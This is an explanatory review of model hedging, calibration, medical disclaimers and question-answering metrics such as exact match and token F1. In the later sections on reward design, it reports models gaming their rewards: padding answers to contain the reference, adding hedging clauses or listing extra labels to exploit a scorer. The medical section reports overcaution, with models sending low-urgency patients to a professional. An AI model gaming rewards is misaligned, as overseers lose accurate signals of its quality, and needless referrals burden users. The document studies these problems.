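*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the complaint that models hedge too much. It tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 MMLU questions, using 49 prompts, and searched the answers for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of uncertainty, such as "I'm not certain, but maybe".

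With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and explicitly asking the models to express their certainty raised it to 65%. Even then, most of the models used confident wording more often than doubtful wording. Across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

The models' confident answers were wrong 47% of the time, only slightly better than even odds. Their wording still carried some information, since their doubtful answers were wrong 68% of the time. Guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time.

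Zhou and colleagues trace the confident wording to preference training. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and the instruction-tuned version expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the version with preference training did the reverse. The researchers then gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with replies worded in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for turning reward scores into predicted preferences, the chance that people would prefer the plain statement to the hedged one is

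exp(4.03) / (exp(4.03) + exp(−1.86)) ≈ 99.7%.

The human ratings behind this reward model were far less one-sided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. As with length, the reward model seems to have turned a slight human preference into a strong one. The raters may have had good reason to prefer answers without hedges, because hedged answers are wrong more often. But a reward model that penalises hedged wording discourages honest hedges as well as evasive ones.

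People in the same study relied on plain statements about as readily as on emphatic ones, so leaving out any mention of certainty has much the same effect on reliance as sounding certain.

A similar claim about images rests on weaker evidence. *VisionTrap* (2025) counted words in models' explanations of their answers to unanswerable questions about images and found "is" 2,033 times and "likely" 123 times. But "is" appears in most explanations, including hedged ones such as "it is unclear". Among words that better indicate confidence, the hedge "suggests" (222 times) was more common than the confident "shows" (142).

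### Disclaimers in medical answers

Users might expect the most caution in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs). The prompts imitated patients' questions, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?"

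They report that disclaimers in answers to text questions fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models, and in answers about images from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The text figures agree with the results for individual models, although only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, represents 2022. The final image figure does not agree with them:

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
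|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The 2023 rows average 20%, close to the published figure, but the 2025 rows average 10.4%, about ten times the published 1.05%. The version in *npj Digital Medicine* repeats the 1.05%, according to Morton's news report, *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. It would be fairer to say that disclaimers nearly disappeared from three developers' models and remained common in Google's.

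The result also depends on a narrow definition of a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and excluded advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both. In July 2025, they collected 908 answers from four models to real patients' written questions. Of these, 97% advised seeing a professional at least under some conditions, and fewer than 1% had neither a referral nor a disclaimer.

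Some of that advice was probably unnecessary. The human raters judged 77 of the 227 questions suitable for self-care or a later check, yet GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mostly told even these patients to see a professional. The models did adjust the strength of the advice, and only 4–10% of their urgent referrals went to low-urgency cases. By 2025, these models had largely dropped the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" but still recommended seeing a doctor in almost every answer.

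Models may give fewer warnings when they interpret images than when they answer text questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on back pain in November 2025. Disclaimers, which here included advice to consult a doctor, appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions but 28% of answers about scans. The text advice was mostly accurate, whereas the models often missed the main problem on the scans, so the less reliable answers carried fewer warnings. The image test had only five cases, all deliberately difficult, so the exact size of the drop means little.

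### Warnings in one place, mistakes in another

An answer can be over-cautious in one part and overconfident in another. A disclaimer or referral applies to the whole answer, and a list of options delays the recommendation. Readers can't judge from either how likely the main claim is to be true.

In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kamgaing Wappi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave three older models hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and asked questions that a parent might ask. Disclaimers appeared in 60% of Claude 3.5's answers, 77% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 97% of GPT-4o's. When asked about surgery, the models typically listed operations without saying which one suited the child, however severe the hip displacement. Yet Claude reported "bilateral hip replacement" in five images of children who had never had surgery.

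In one error, Gemini hedged in the wrong place. It reported small metallic markers, "likely surgical clips", in an X-ray that contained no metal. "Likely" applied only to what the markers were, so a parent who noticed the hedge would have doubted that they were clips rather than that they existed.

A warning that appears regardless of the evidence also carries no information about risk. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions and adds a disclaimer to 97% of its answers, right and wrong alike. A reader who sees the disclaimer should still put the chance of error at 40%. Now suppose the model hedges in 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is

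(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 82%,

and for an unhedged answer it is about 18%. The second model hedges about a third as often as the first adds disclaimers, but its hedges help the reader decide which answers to check.

*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used only ten fictional descriptions of eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that could have harmed the patient.

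### What one calibrated hedge is worth

Stated confidence is calibrated if claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Suppose a gardener sends a photograph of a rose with spotted leaves. There are five plausible causes, and the gardener has no idea which is right, so the uncertainty is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

One model replies that the cause could be black spot, downy mildew, rust, spray damage or a nutrient deficiency. If the gardener already had these five in mind, the reply supplies 0 bits. Another replies, "Probably black spot, about 80%." If the other four causes share the remaining 20% equally, the uncertainty that remains is

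−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.12 bits.

The short hedge supplies 1.2 bits of information. With it, the gardener can also treat for black spot first and reconsider if that fails. A treatment picked at random from the list would be right one time in five.

The list is more informative if the gardener started with more possible causes, since it then rules some out. With 20 equally likely causes and the true one certain to be on the list, it gives log₂(20/5) = 2 bits. The single hedge still gives more, about 2.75 bits, with the other 19 causes sharing the remaining 20% equally. The list gives more information than the hedge only when the gardener starts with more than 257 causes.

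A hedge is more useful with a number because words alone are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%.

All of this assumes that the 80% is honest. Suppose the model says 80% but is right only half the time. One can measure the cost as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the gardener had assigned to the true cause. With the original five causes, the average cost is

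−0.5 log₂ 0.8 − 0.5 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 2.32 bits,

exactly what it would be with the unranked list. If the model is right less than half the time, the gardener would be better off with the list.

### How well calibrated vision-language models are

Confidence scores from vision-language models do not yet seem reliable. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the consistency of its answers was used as the measure of confidence. All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94.3% but was right 60.5% of the time. Larger models were more often right within most families, but they were not better calibrated.

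The models' own stated confidence was generally even less reliable. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it averaged 0.243 on questions with fixed options and 0.419 on open-ended ones. Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Fitting a simple correction curve to past results reduced the errors to about 0.04, so a developer can bring stated confidence much closer to actual accuracy without retraining the model.

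A correction curve does not change how answers rank by confidence, however, so a model that is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one remains so after the correction. A model that is right 80% of the time could achieve perfect calibration by attaching "80%" to every answer, but that would not help anyone find the mistakes. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking, especially for open-ended questions, by adding a separate signal of whether the answer depended on the image.

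In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether expressing doubt changes the confidence a model states. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version trained to be better calibrated, mainly on mathematical problems with images. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in the reasoning of 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the calibrated version's. The researchers measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49% for the calibrated one. Confidence did not fall consistently in either model. In one case, the original model expressed doubt six times, reached a wrong answer and stated its confidence as 9 out of 10.

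Yang and colleagues also hid each model's reasoning from it before it stated its confidence. Hiding part of the reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend only loosely on the reasoning the user reads. These models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Hedging words are also unreliable when language models answer text questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of answers containing a given expression changes from one set of questions to another, as does the ranking of expressions by accuracy. A user who learned how accurate a model's "probably" answers were on one subject could not assume the same accuracy on another.

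Developers can also directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a medical vision-language model with a logarithmic scoring rule. In the rule's basic form, a model that states confidence p receives a reward of log p if it is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is 80%, its average reward in natural logarithms is −0.50 for stating 80%, −0.69 for 50% and −0.93 for 99%, so the average is highest when it states its true chance. The method can attach a confidence to each statement in a report, which lets a radiologist check the doubtful findings first.

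## How do exact match and F1 score a long but correct answer?

Exact match gives a long correct answer a score of zero, and token F1 gives it a score that falls with every extra word. Both only compare an answer's words with those of a reference answer, so a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. Neither measures whether a hedge is honest or a warning is useful. The usual versions of both scores come from a task that left little room for long answers.

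### Scores made for copied phrases

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a phrase that the model has to find in the paragraph, such as "gravity" for "What causes precipitation to fall?" Rajpurkar and colleagues note that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. For the test questions, they had at least two more people mark the shortest phrase that answered each one, so the reference answers are short by design.

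Scoring begins with normalisation, which removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and usually changes capitals to lower case. Exact match is then 1 if the answer is identical to any reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit for the words that the answer and the reference share, in any order. If the answer has n words, the reference has r, and they share s, then

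precision = s / n,

recall = s / r,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (n + r).

Extra words in the answer lower precision, and reference words missing from the answer lower recall. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. A model's overall score is the average over all questions.

Even people lose points under these rules. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against the others', exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words that one person included and another left out, as in "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". After normalisation, the first phrase has four words and the second has two, so exact match is 0 and F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.67. The scores penalised harmless extra words from the start, but the penalty was modest when every answer was a phrase taken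 from a paragraph.

### A correct sentence and a wrong city

Models trained to follow instructions tend to answer in full sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about where the boy band One Direction are from. The reference answer is "London, England". GPT-3.5 replied that the band are from London, England, and Mullingar, Ireland. Adlakha and colleagues also accept Mullingar as correct. The table compares this reply with several other answers.

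| Answer | Quality | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, England | Correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One Direction are from London, England | Correct | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5's full reply | Correct, with an extra detail | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| London, Ontario | Wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| England | Correct but vague | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
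| London, England, or Dublin, Ireland | Undecided | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Exact match gives the same score to every answer except the first. F1 gives the wrong city the same score as the correct sentence, and gives GPT-3.5's full reply the lowest score. The two less specific answers, the country alone and the choice between two cities, both score higher than the correct sentence. F1 therefore favours short answers, whether or not they are specific.

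### How quickly F1 falls with length

If an answer contains all the words of the reference, then s = r and the formula becomes

F1 = 2r / (r + n).

| Words in the answer | One-word reference | Two-word reference | Five-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 41 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 73 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The rows for 41 and 73 words correspond to the average lengths of answers from human describers and GPT-4V, respectively, in Huh and colleagues' study. A describer's answer of average length would have an F1 score below 0.1 against a crowd worker's one- or two-word answer, even if it contained every word of the crowd worker's answer.

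F1 drops below 0.5 once a correct answer is more than three times as long as the reference, so the wrong answer "London, Ontario" would score higher than any correct answer of more than six words.

Small choices in normalisation also affect the score. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, report that "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 against the reference "Sweden", which is the F1 score when all four words are counted. Removing "the", as Rajpurkar and colleagues do, would leave three words and raise the score to 0.50.

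Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini questions about long conversations and changed only the answering prompt. Average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another, and 52.9% with a third that asked for terse answers. They attribute the whole difference to verbosity, although a prompt can also change how many answers are right.

### What human judges accepted

To see how often the scores reject good answers, Adlakha and colleagues had people judge 1,200 model answers. Four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) each answered 300 questions, drawn in equal parts from Natural Questions (Google searches), HotpotQA (questions that require combining two Wikipedia passages) and TopiOCQA (conversations). The models received passages from a search system, and the sample included only questions for which the search had found the right passage, so any mistake was the model's. Two graduate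 students judged only the part of each answer that bore on the question, and a third judgment settled disagreements.

The judges accepted 961 answers and rejected 239. The table shows how four automatic scores rated the same answers. The last column gives each score's rank correlation with the judges' verdicts, multiplied by 100.

| Score | Mean for correct answers | Median for correct answers | Mean for incorrect answers | Correlation with judges |
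|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 47 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 67 |

Exact match credited 22% of the correct answers and only one of the 239 incorrect ones, so nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers. Among the scores that compare words, recall agreed most closely with the judges. Adlakha and colleagues think this is because recall does not penalise extra words, though that leniency causes other problems. Recall also did better than BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's internal representations and had a correlation of only 32.

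Adlakha and colleagues also used F1 as a pass/fail test, accepting any answer that scored at least 0.5. At this cut-off, F1 rejects about 61% of correct answers. They report 39% in two places, once as the share of correct answers that F1 accepts and once as the share it rejects. The first must be right, because the median correct answer scored 0.33, so at least half fell below 0.5, and 448 of the 961 correct answers (47%) scored 0.3 or less.

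The researchers sorted those 448 answers by what had gone wrong. The largest group, 60.81%, were "more elaborate answers". In one case, the question was which theatre has the composer of the musical *Big Fish* as a resident artist, and the reference was "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca named the theatre in a full sentence that repeated the question, gave the composer's name and added that the theatre is in New York City. After normalisation, its answer has 20 words and the reference has three, so F1 is 6/23 ≈ 0.26.

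Another 10.81% were answers to open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was. The reference describes illegal activities by members of the Nixon administration, while Flan-T5's answer describes a political scandal that led to Nixon's resignation. Shortening that answer would not make it match the reference, because it gives different facts about the scandal.

### A reversed ranking

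If a score lowered every model's results equally, it would still rank them correctly. But models differ in how much they write. Adlakha and colleagues compared the four instruction-following models with FiD, a much smaller model that had been trained separately on each set of questions and so answered in the style of its references. These are the results on Natural Questions, in percent:

| Model | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
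|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 59.28 | 9.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.98 | 16.22 | 1.41 |
| FiD | 54.45 | 53.93 | 46.57 |
| Flan-T5 | 54.03 | 50.62 | 41.16 |
| Alpaca | 48.82 | 19.5 | 8.84 |

FiD ranks first and Llama-2 last by exact match and F1, but Llama-2 ranks first by recall. FiD's exact match is 73 times Llama-2's, yet FiD's answers contained slightly fewer of the reference words. This shows that the gap in exact match came mostly from a difference in style, though it doesn't prove that Llama-2 was right more often, since longer answers have more chances to include the right words.

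Reference length also affects the scores. GPT-3.5's recall was almost the same on HotpotQA (66.8%) and TopiOCQA (67.4%), but its F1 was 22.5% on HotpotQA and 34.3% on TopiOCQA. References average about 2.5 words in HotpotQA and 11 in TopiOCQA, and under the F1 formula, extra words lower the score less when the reference is longer.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps on four sets of questions whose answers mostly appear in a given text. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% on exact match and 26.1% on F1, while three LLM judges accepted 85–89% of its answers. Across eight models, the average correlation with human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best LLM judge.

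The correlation for exact match may be unfairly low. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the human-judged sample matched a reference exactly, although 61% of its answers did on one of the four full sets. A random sample would almost certainly have included some matches, so this sample seems to overrepresent questions on which exact match fails.

### The equivalent score for images

Research on visual question answering has its own version of exact match. Stanislaw Antol and colleagues introduced VQA accuracy in 2015, with a collection of questions about images that ten people had each answered. The score of a model's answer is

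VQA accuracy = min(number of people who gave the same answer / 3, 1).

An answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it. In practice, scoring programs apply the formula to every group of nine people and average the results, so an answer that only one person gave earns 0.3 rather than 0.33.

Ten references help when people choose different words, but they help little when the model's answer is long. If everyone wrote "right" when asked where the hydrant was, exact match would score the reply "on the right" 0, and F1 would score it 0.67.

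Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, studied 400 answers that scored below 0.5 on VQA accuracy but that at least four of five people judged correct. In 27.75% of them, the answer differed from the references in how specific or wordy it was. The most common reason for the low scores, at 34.25%, was that the question had several valid answers. Synonyms accounted for 21%, and an answer could be counted under more than one reason.

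The score was not wrong in all 400 cases. Mañas and colleagues judged that the people were wrong in 8.25% of them. Another 18% involved a poor question or a generic reply, such as "many" to a question about how many sheep there were. People accepted the generic replies as true, but someone who wanted a number would have learned little from them.

In a larger test of about 22,100 answers, VQA accuracy wrongly failed 3,601, or about 16%. People rejected only 379 answers that had scored above 0.5.

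### LAVE: a language model as grader

Mañas and colleagues proposed a replacement called LAVE, in which a language model grades the answer. It receives the question, the reference answers, the model's answer and eight worked examples of grading, but not the image. It first writes a reason and then gives a rating R of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of

(R − 1) / 2.

BLIP-2, a vision-language model, was asked what was ironic about a photograph of a boat on a street. It answered "there is a boat on the street". The reference answers included "boat is on land" and "boat on dry land", and the model's answer scored 0 by VQA accuracy and 1 by LAVE.

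The researchers compared both scores with human judgments for nine combinations of model and question set. The table shows three of these and the overall result, again as rank correlations multiplied by 100. The LAVE figures use GPT-3.5 as the grader.

| Answers tested | VQA accuracy | LAVE |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 on VQAv2 (ten references per question) | 71.54 | 74.25 |
| BLIP-2 on VG-QA (one reference per question) | 41.19 | 60.19 |
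| BLIP, trained on VG-QA, on VQAv2 | 84.85 | 83.63 |
| All nine combinations | 60.13 | 68.91 |

LAVE's advantage over VQA accuracy for BLIP-2 was much larger when there was only one reference answer. With ten, VQA accuracy did nearly as well because the references were more likely to include the model's wording.

BLIP, an older model, made more mistakes than BLIP-2, and VQA accuracy was slightly better than language models at grading its answers. Mañas and colleagues explain that VQA accuracy is good at rejecting wrong answers, some of which language models accept. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted the uninformative answer "sink" to the question "What is this kind of sink called?"

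### When a change of style looks like progress

The models in the LAVE study wrote short answers, so the study probably understates the problem for longer answers. Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023), in *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, tested LLaVA, whose training on GPT-4's conversations had made its answers wordy. LLaVA's VQA accuracy was 0.38% on A-OKVQA, whose questions require general knowledge as well as the image.

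Awal and colleagues then had a small language model extract a short answer from each reply before scoring. They also removed prepositions and reduced words to their basic forms. These steps raised LLaVA's score to 50.71% and Kosmos-2's from 13.73% to 39.67%. The largest BLIP-2, which already answered briefly, rose only from 50.28% to 53.17%. LLaVA's answers were nearly as good as BLIP-2's, although its original score had made it seem unable to do the task.

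The same distortion can make a technique look effective when it only changes the form of the answers. Showing LLaVA written examples of questions with short answers seemed to raise its accuracy by 7.87 points, because the examples taught it the expected format. When Awal and colleagues extracted the short answers from LLaVA's responses before scoring them, the examples lowered its accuracy by 4.84 points.

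The problem persists in newer research. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines TTRV, a method that trains a vision-language model on unlabelled questions by rewarding the answers it gives most often. Across three models and eight sets of visual questions, TTRV turned 4,131 answers from failures into exact matches. In 72.3% of them, the original answer already contained a correct reference answer, and training only trimmed or reworded the original.

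After TTRV, average exact match rose by 3.36 points, even though the share of responses that contained a reference answer fell by 0.41 points. In one example, the untrained model wrote a full sentence saying that three giraffes were standing near each other. After TTRV it answered "3", but there were four giraffes.

He and colleagues still use exact match as the main score for their method, and report F1 in an appendix. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports F1 and exact match for a set of conversational questions, because these are the standard measures for that set. Using the same scores as earlier studies makes comparison easier, but the comparison is fair only if the models write answers of similar length.

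### Where the scores are still suitable

When exact match accepts an answer, the answer is almost always right. *CLEV* (2025), on using several language models as graders, reports that exact match severely understates model performance but that its positive verdicts agree strongly with human ones. Exact match can therefore serve as a first check that takes almost no compute, and Ho and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge only for the answers it rejects.

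Exact match and F1 also suit yes/no questions, but only if the model answers in one word. Ho and colleagues left these questions out of their study because both scores handle them well. Adlakha and colleagues, however, mention a case where the reference was "yes" and the model replied, "yes, he is member of the band". After normalisation the reply has six words, so its F1 is 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

Word-overlap scores can also rank whole systems much as people do when the answers are mostly names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, three metrics similar to F1 correlated above 0.85 with human rankings of the systems on text questions. LLM judges did better and were more reliable for scoring single answers. The ranking of FiD and Llama-2 suggests that overlap scores would do much worse if some systems answered with a name and others with a paragraph.

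Exact match is appropriate when the task requires a specific answer format. For example, if a program needs a bare number to fill in a field, it is fair to score a sentence containing the right number as 0.

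## Can word-overlap scores be changed to reward short, decisive answers?

Word-overlap scores can reward short answers, but they cannot reliably reward decisive ones. Token F1 already penalises length, but a useful reason lowers the score as much as filler of the same length, because F1 penalises every word outside the reference answer equally.

### One diagnosis and three answers

Suppose a gardener sends a photograph of a leaf with white patches and asks what is wrong with it. The reference answer is "powdery mildew".

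| Answer | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could be powdery mildew, downy mildew, rust or botrytis | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| This is powdery mildew and no treatment is needed now | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| This is not powdery mildew | 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The two ten-word answers get the same scores, although one lists four possible diseases and the other names one and tells the gardener what to do. The denial is wrong, but it has the highest F1 because it is the shortest. Exact match gives all three answers 0.

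F1 depends only on the number of words in the answer, the number in the reference, and the number they share. For both ten-word answers, these counts are 10, 2 and 2, so any formula that uses only these counts must give both answers the same score, however it weights precision against recall. Words such as "could" and "not", which distinguish a committed answer from an evasion or a denial, count only as extra words. A fix therefore has to use information beyond these counts.

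### Giving credit wherever the reference appears

A common fix is to accept any answer that contains the reference. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers use this containment test more often than strict exact match, because the models' correct answers are often wordy. Token recall is a looser version that gives partial credit. Both stop a correct sentence from scoring 0, but they give full marks to all three answers about mildew, and would do the same for an answer listing every disease in a textbook.

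Models trained to maximise such a score learn to exploit it. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model to answer questions using a search engine. When they rewarded answers for containing the reference, the model often wrote long ones that included the right answer among irrelevant details. They also trained versions on exact match and F1, then scored all three by containment on three sets of questions. The version trained on F1 averaged 60.6%, the one trained on containment 59.5% and the one trained on exact match 39.7%.

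Penalising extra words thus did not lower the score, even on a measure that ignores them. The one-point lead over containment could be chance, though, and most of the references were names or dates, so a model could add little that was useful. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also reports overlong answers and switched to F1, but it attributes them to exact match. Strict exact match would give a long answer 0, so that study probably used a version that accepted containment.

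F1 does not fully prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Rewarding recall made it write far too many critiques, and a reward based partly on F1 eventually led it to repeat the same one.

*CoRe* (2026) describes the case most like the hedged list, in which a language model rewrites queries for a video search engine. The system that scored the rewrites slightly favoured overlapping words, and the model learned to add hedging clauses naming several things the user might want.

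### Penalising length

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, met the same problem when they trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Their score ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words cost nothing and increased the chance of a match. The model responded by writing long lists. The researchers then multiplied the score by a penalty whenever the answer had more emotion words than the reference. For m words in the answer and k in the reference, they tried three penalties:

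1 / (m − k + 1), k / m, and log k / log m.

All three penalties stopped the long lists. Performance was 68.39 without a penalty and 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05 with the penalties, so the extra words had contributed very little. Lian and colleagues prefer the two milder penalties because the strictest, 1 / (m − k + 1), degraded the reward.

These penalties are more useful than a plain limit on length because they count emotion words rather than all words. Under k / m, counting every word would multiply the scores of both ten-word answers about mildew by 2/10. Counting diagnoses would multiply the list's score by 1/4 and leave the other answer's score unchanged despite its advice about treatment. But the denial would also keep its full score, because it too names just one diagnosis. The method also needs a way to recognise a diagnosis in free text.

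### Adding reference answers

A test can also include more reference answers and score each response against the one it matches best. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Increasing the references per question from one to an average of three raised F1 by about 7.5 points for each of three systems. The best system's F1 rose from 87.3% to 95.0%, still slightly below the 96.8% of its answers that human raters accepted.

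In the mildew example, adding the reference "powdery mildew, no treatment needed" ranks the answers correctly. The decisive answer rises to 0.67, while the denial stays at 0.57 and the list at 0.33. But this works only because the new reference is worded like the decisive answer. "This is powdery mildew and you can leave it alone" gives the same advice but scores 0.33, lower than the 0.57 for the opposite advice, "This is powdery mildew and treatment is needed now".

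### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. *ReasonVQA* (2025), a test that requires outside knowledge about images, computes its reported accuracies this way. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) uses embedding similarity for open-ended answers and exact match for the rest.

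Such a score can differ between the two ten-word answers, since all their words affect the embeddings. But it may still be higher for the wrong one, because a list of plant diseases is closer in topic to "powdery mildew" than advice about treatment is.

Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether similarity scores can distinguish vague labels from wrong ones. They used two measures based on a tree of categories. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path from the root of the tree that is correct, and hierarchical recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers. Suppose the correct path runs from plant disease to fungal disease to powdery mildew:

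| Answer | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fungal disease | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Rust | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The vague answer and the wrong one cover the same share of the correct path, but only the wrong one loses precision, a difference that token F1 does not capture.

On pairs of labels from a tree of 10,000 species, sentence embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.02 with hierarchical precision and 0.25 with hierarchical recall, so they barely reflected whether a label was on the wrong branch. They did better on a tree of everyday categories, where the correlations were 0.34 and 0.31. The hierarchical measures suit questions that ask what something is, if a tree of labels exists. Because these measures place each answer at a single point in the tree, they have no obvious way to score a list of four diseases or a denial.

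### Judging whether an answer can replace the reference

Bulian and colleagues propose a different standard, answer equivalence. An answer passes if it could replace the reference answer for someone asking that question. It must keep all the relevant information in the reference without adding anything misleading or too much superfluous information.

This relation is asymmetric, despite its name. Asked why Warsaw has so many plant species, one system answered that the city lies in the border region of several big floral regions, while the reference was just "location". That answer can replace the reference, but the reverse swap would lose information. F1 is 0.14 whichever of the two is the reference, because its formula treats answer and reference identically.

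By this definition, the decisive answer about mildew passes if the gardener wants to know what to do, because the advice adds relevant information. The list fails because its alternatives are misleading, and the denial fails because it contradicts the reference.

Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers that did not exactly match a reference. Raters considered 55% of the answers equivalent to the reference. The ratings also support the criticism that F1 gives a "false impression of graduality". The share of acceptable answers was similar across F1 scores above zero, so an answer scoring 0.6 was about as likely to be acceptable as one scoring 0.3. In their data, "rain" scored 0.67 against the reference "infrequent rain", although the two describe very different climates.

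The researchers then trained a small language model, BEM, to predict the ratings from the question, the reference and the answer. Its predictions matched people's ratings on 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 76.0% for F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 70.3% for BERTScore, an embedding-based score. A version of BEM that treated the answer and reference symmetrically reached 84.6%, which suggests that the asymmetry matters.

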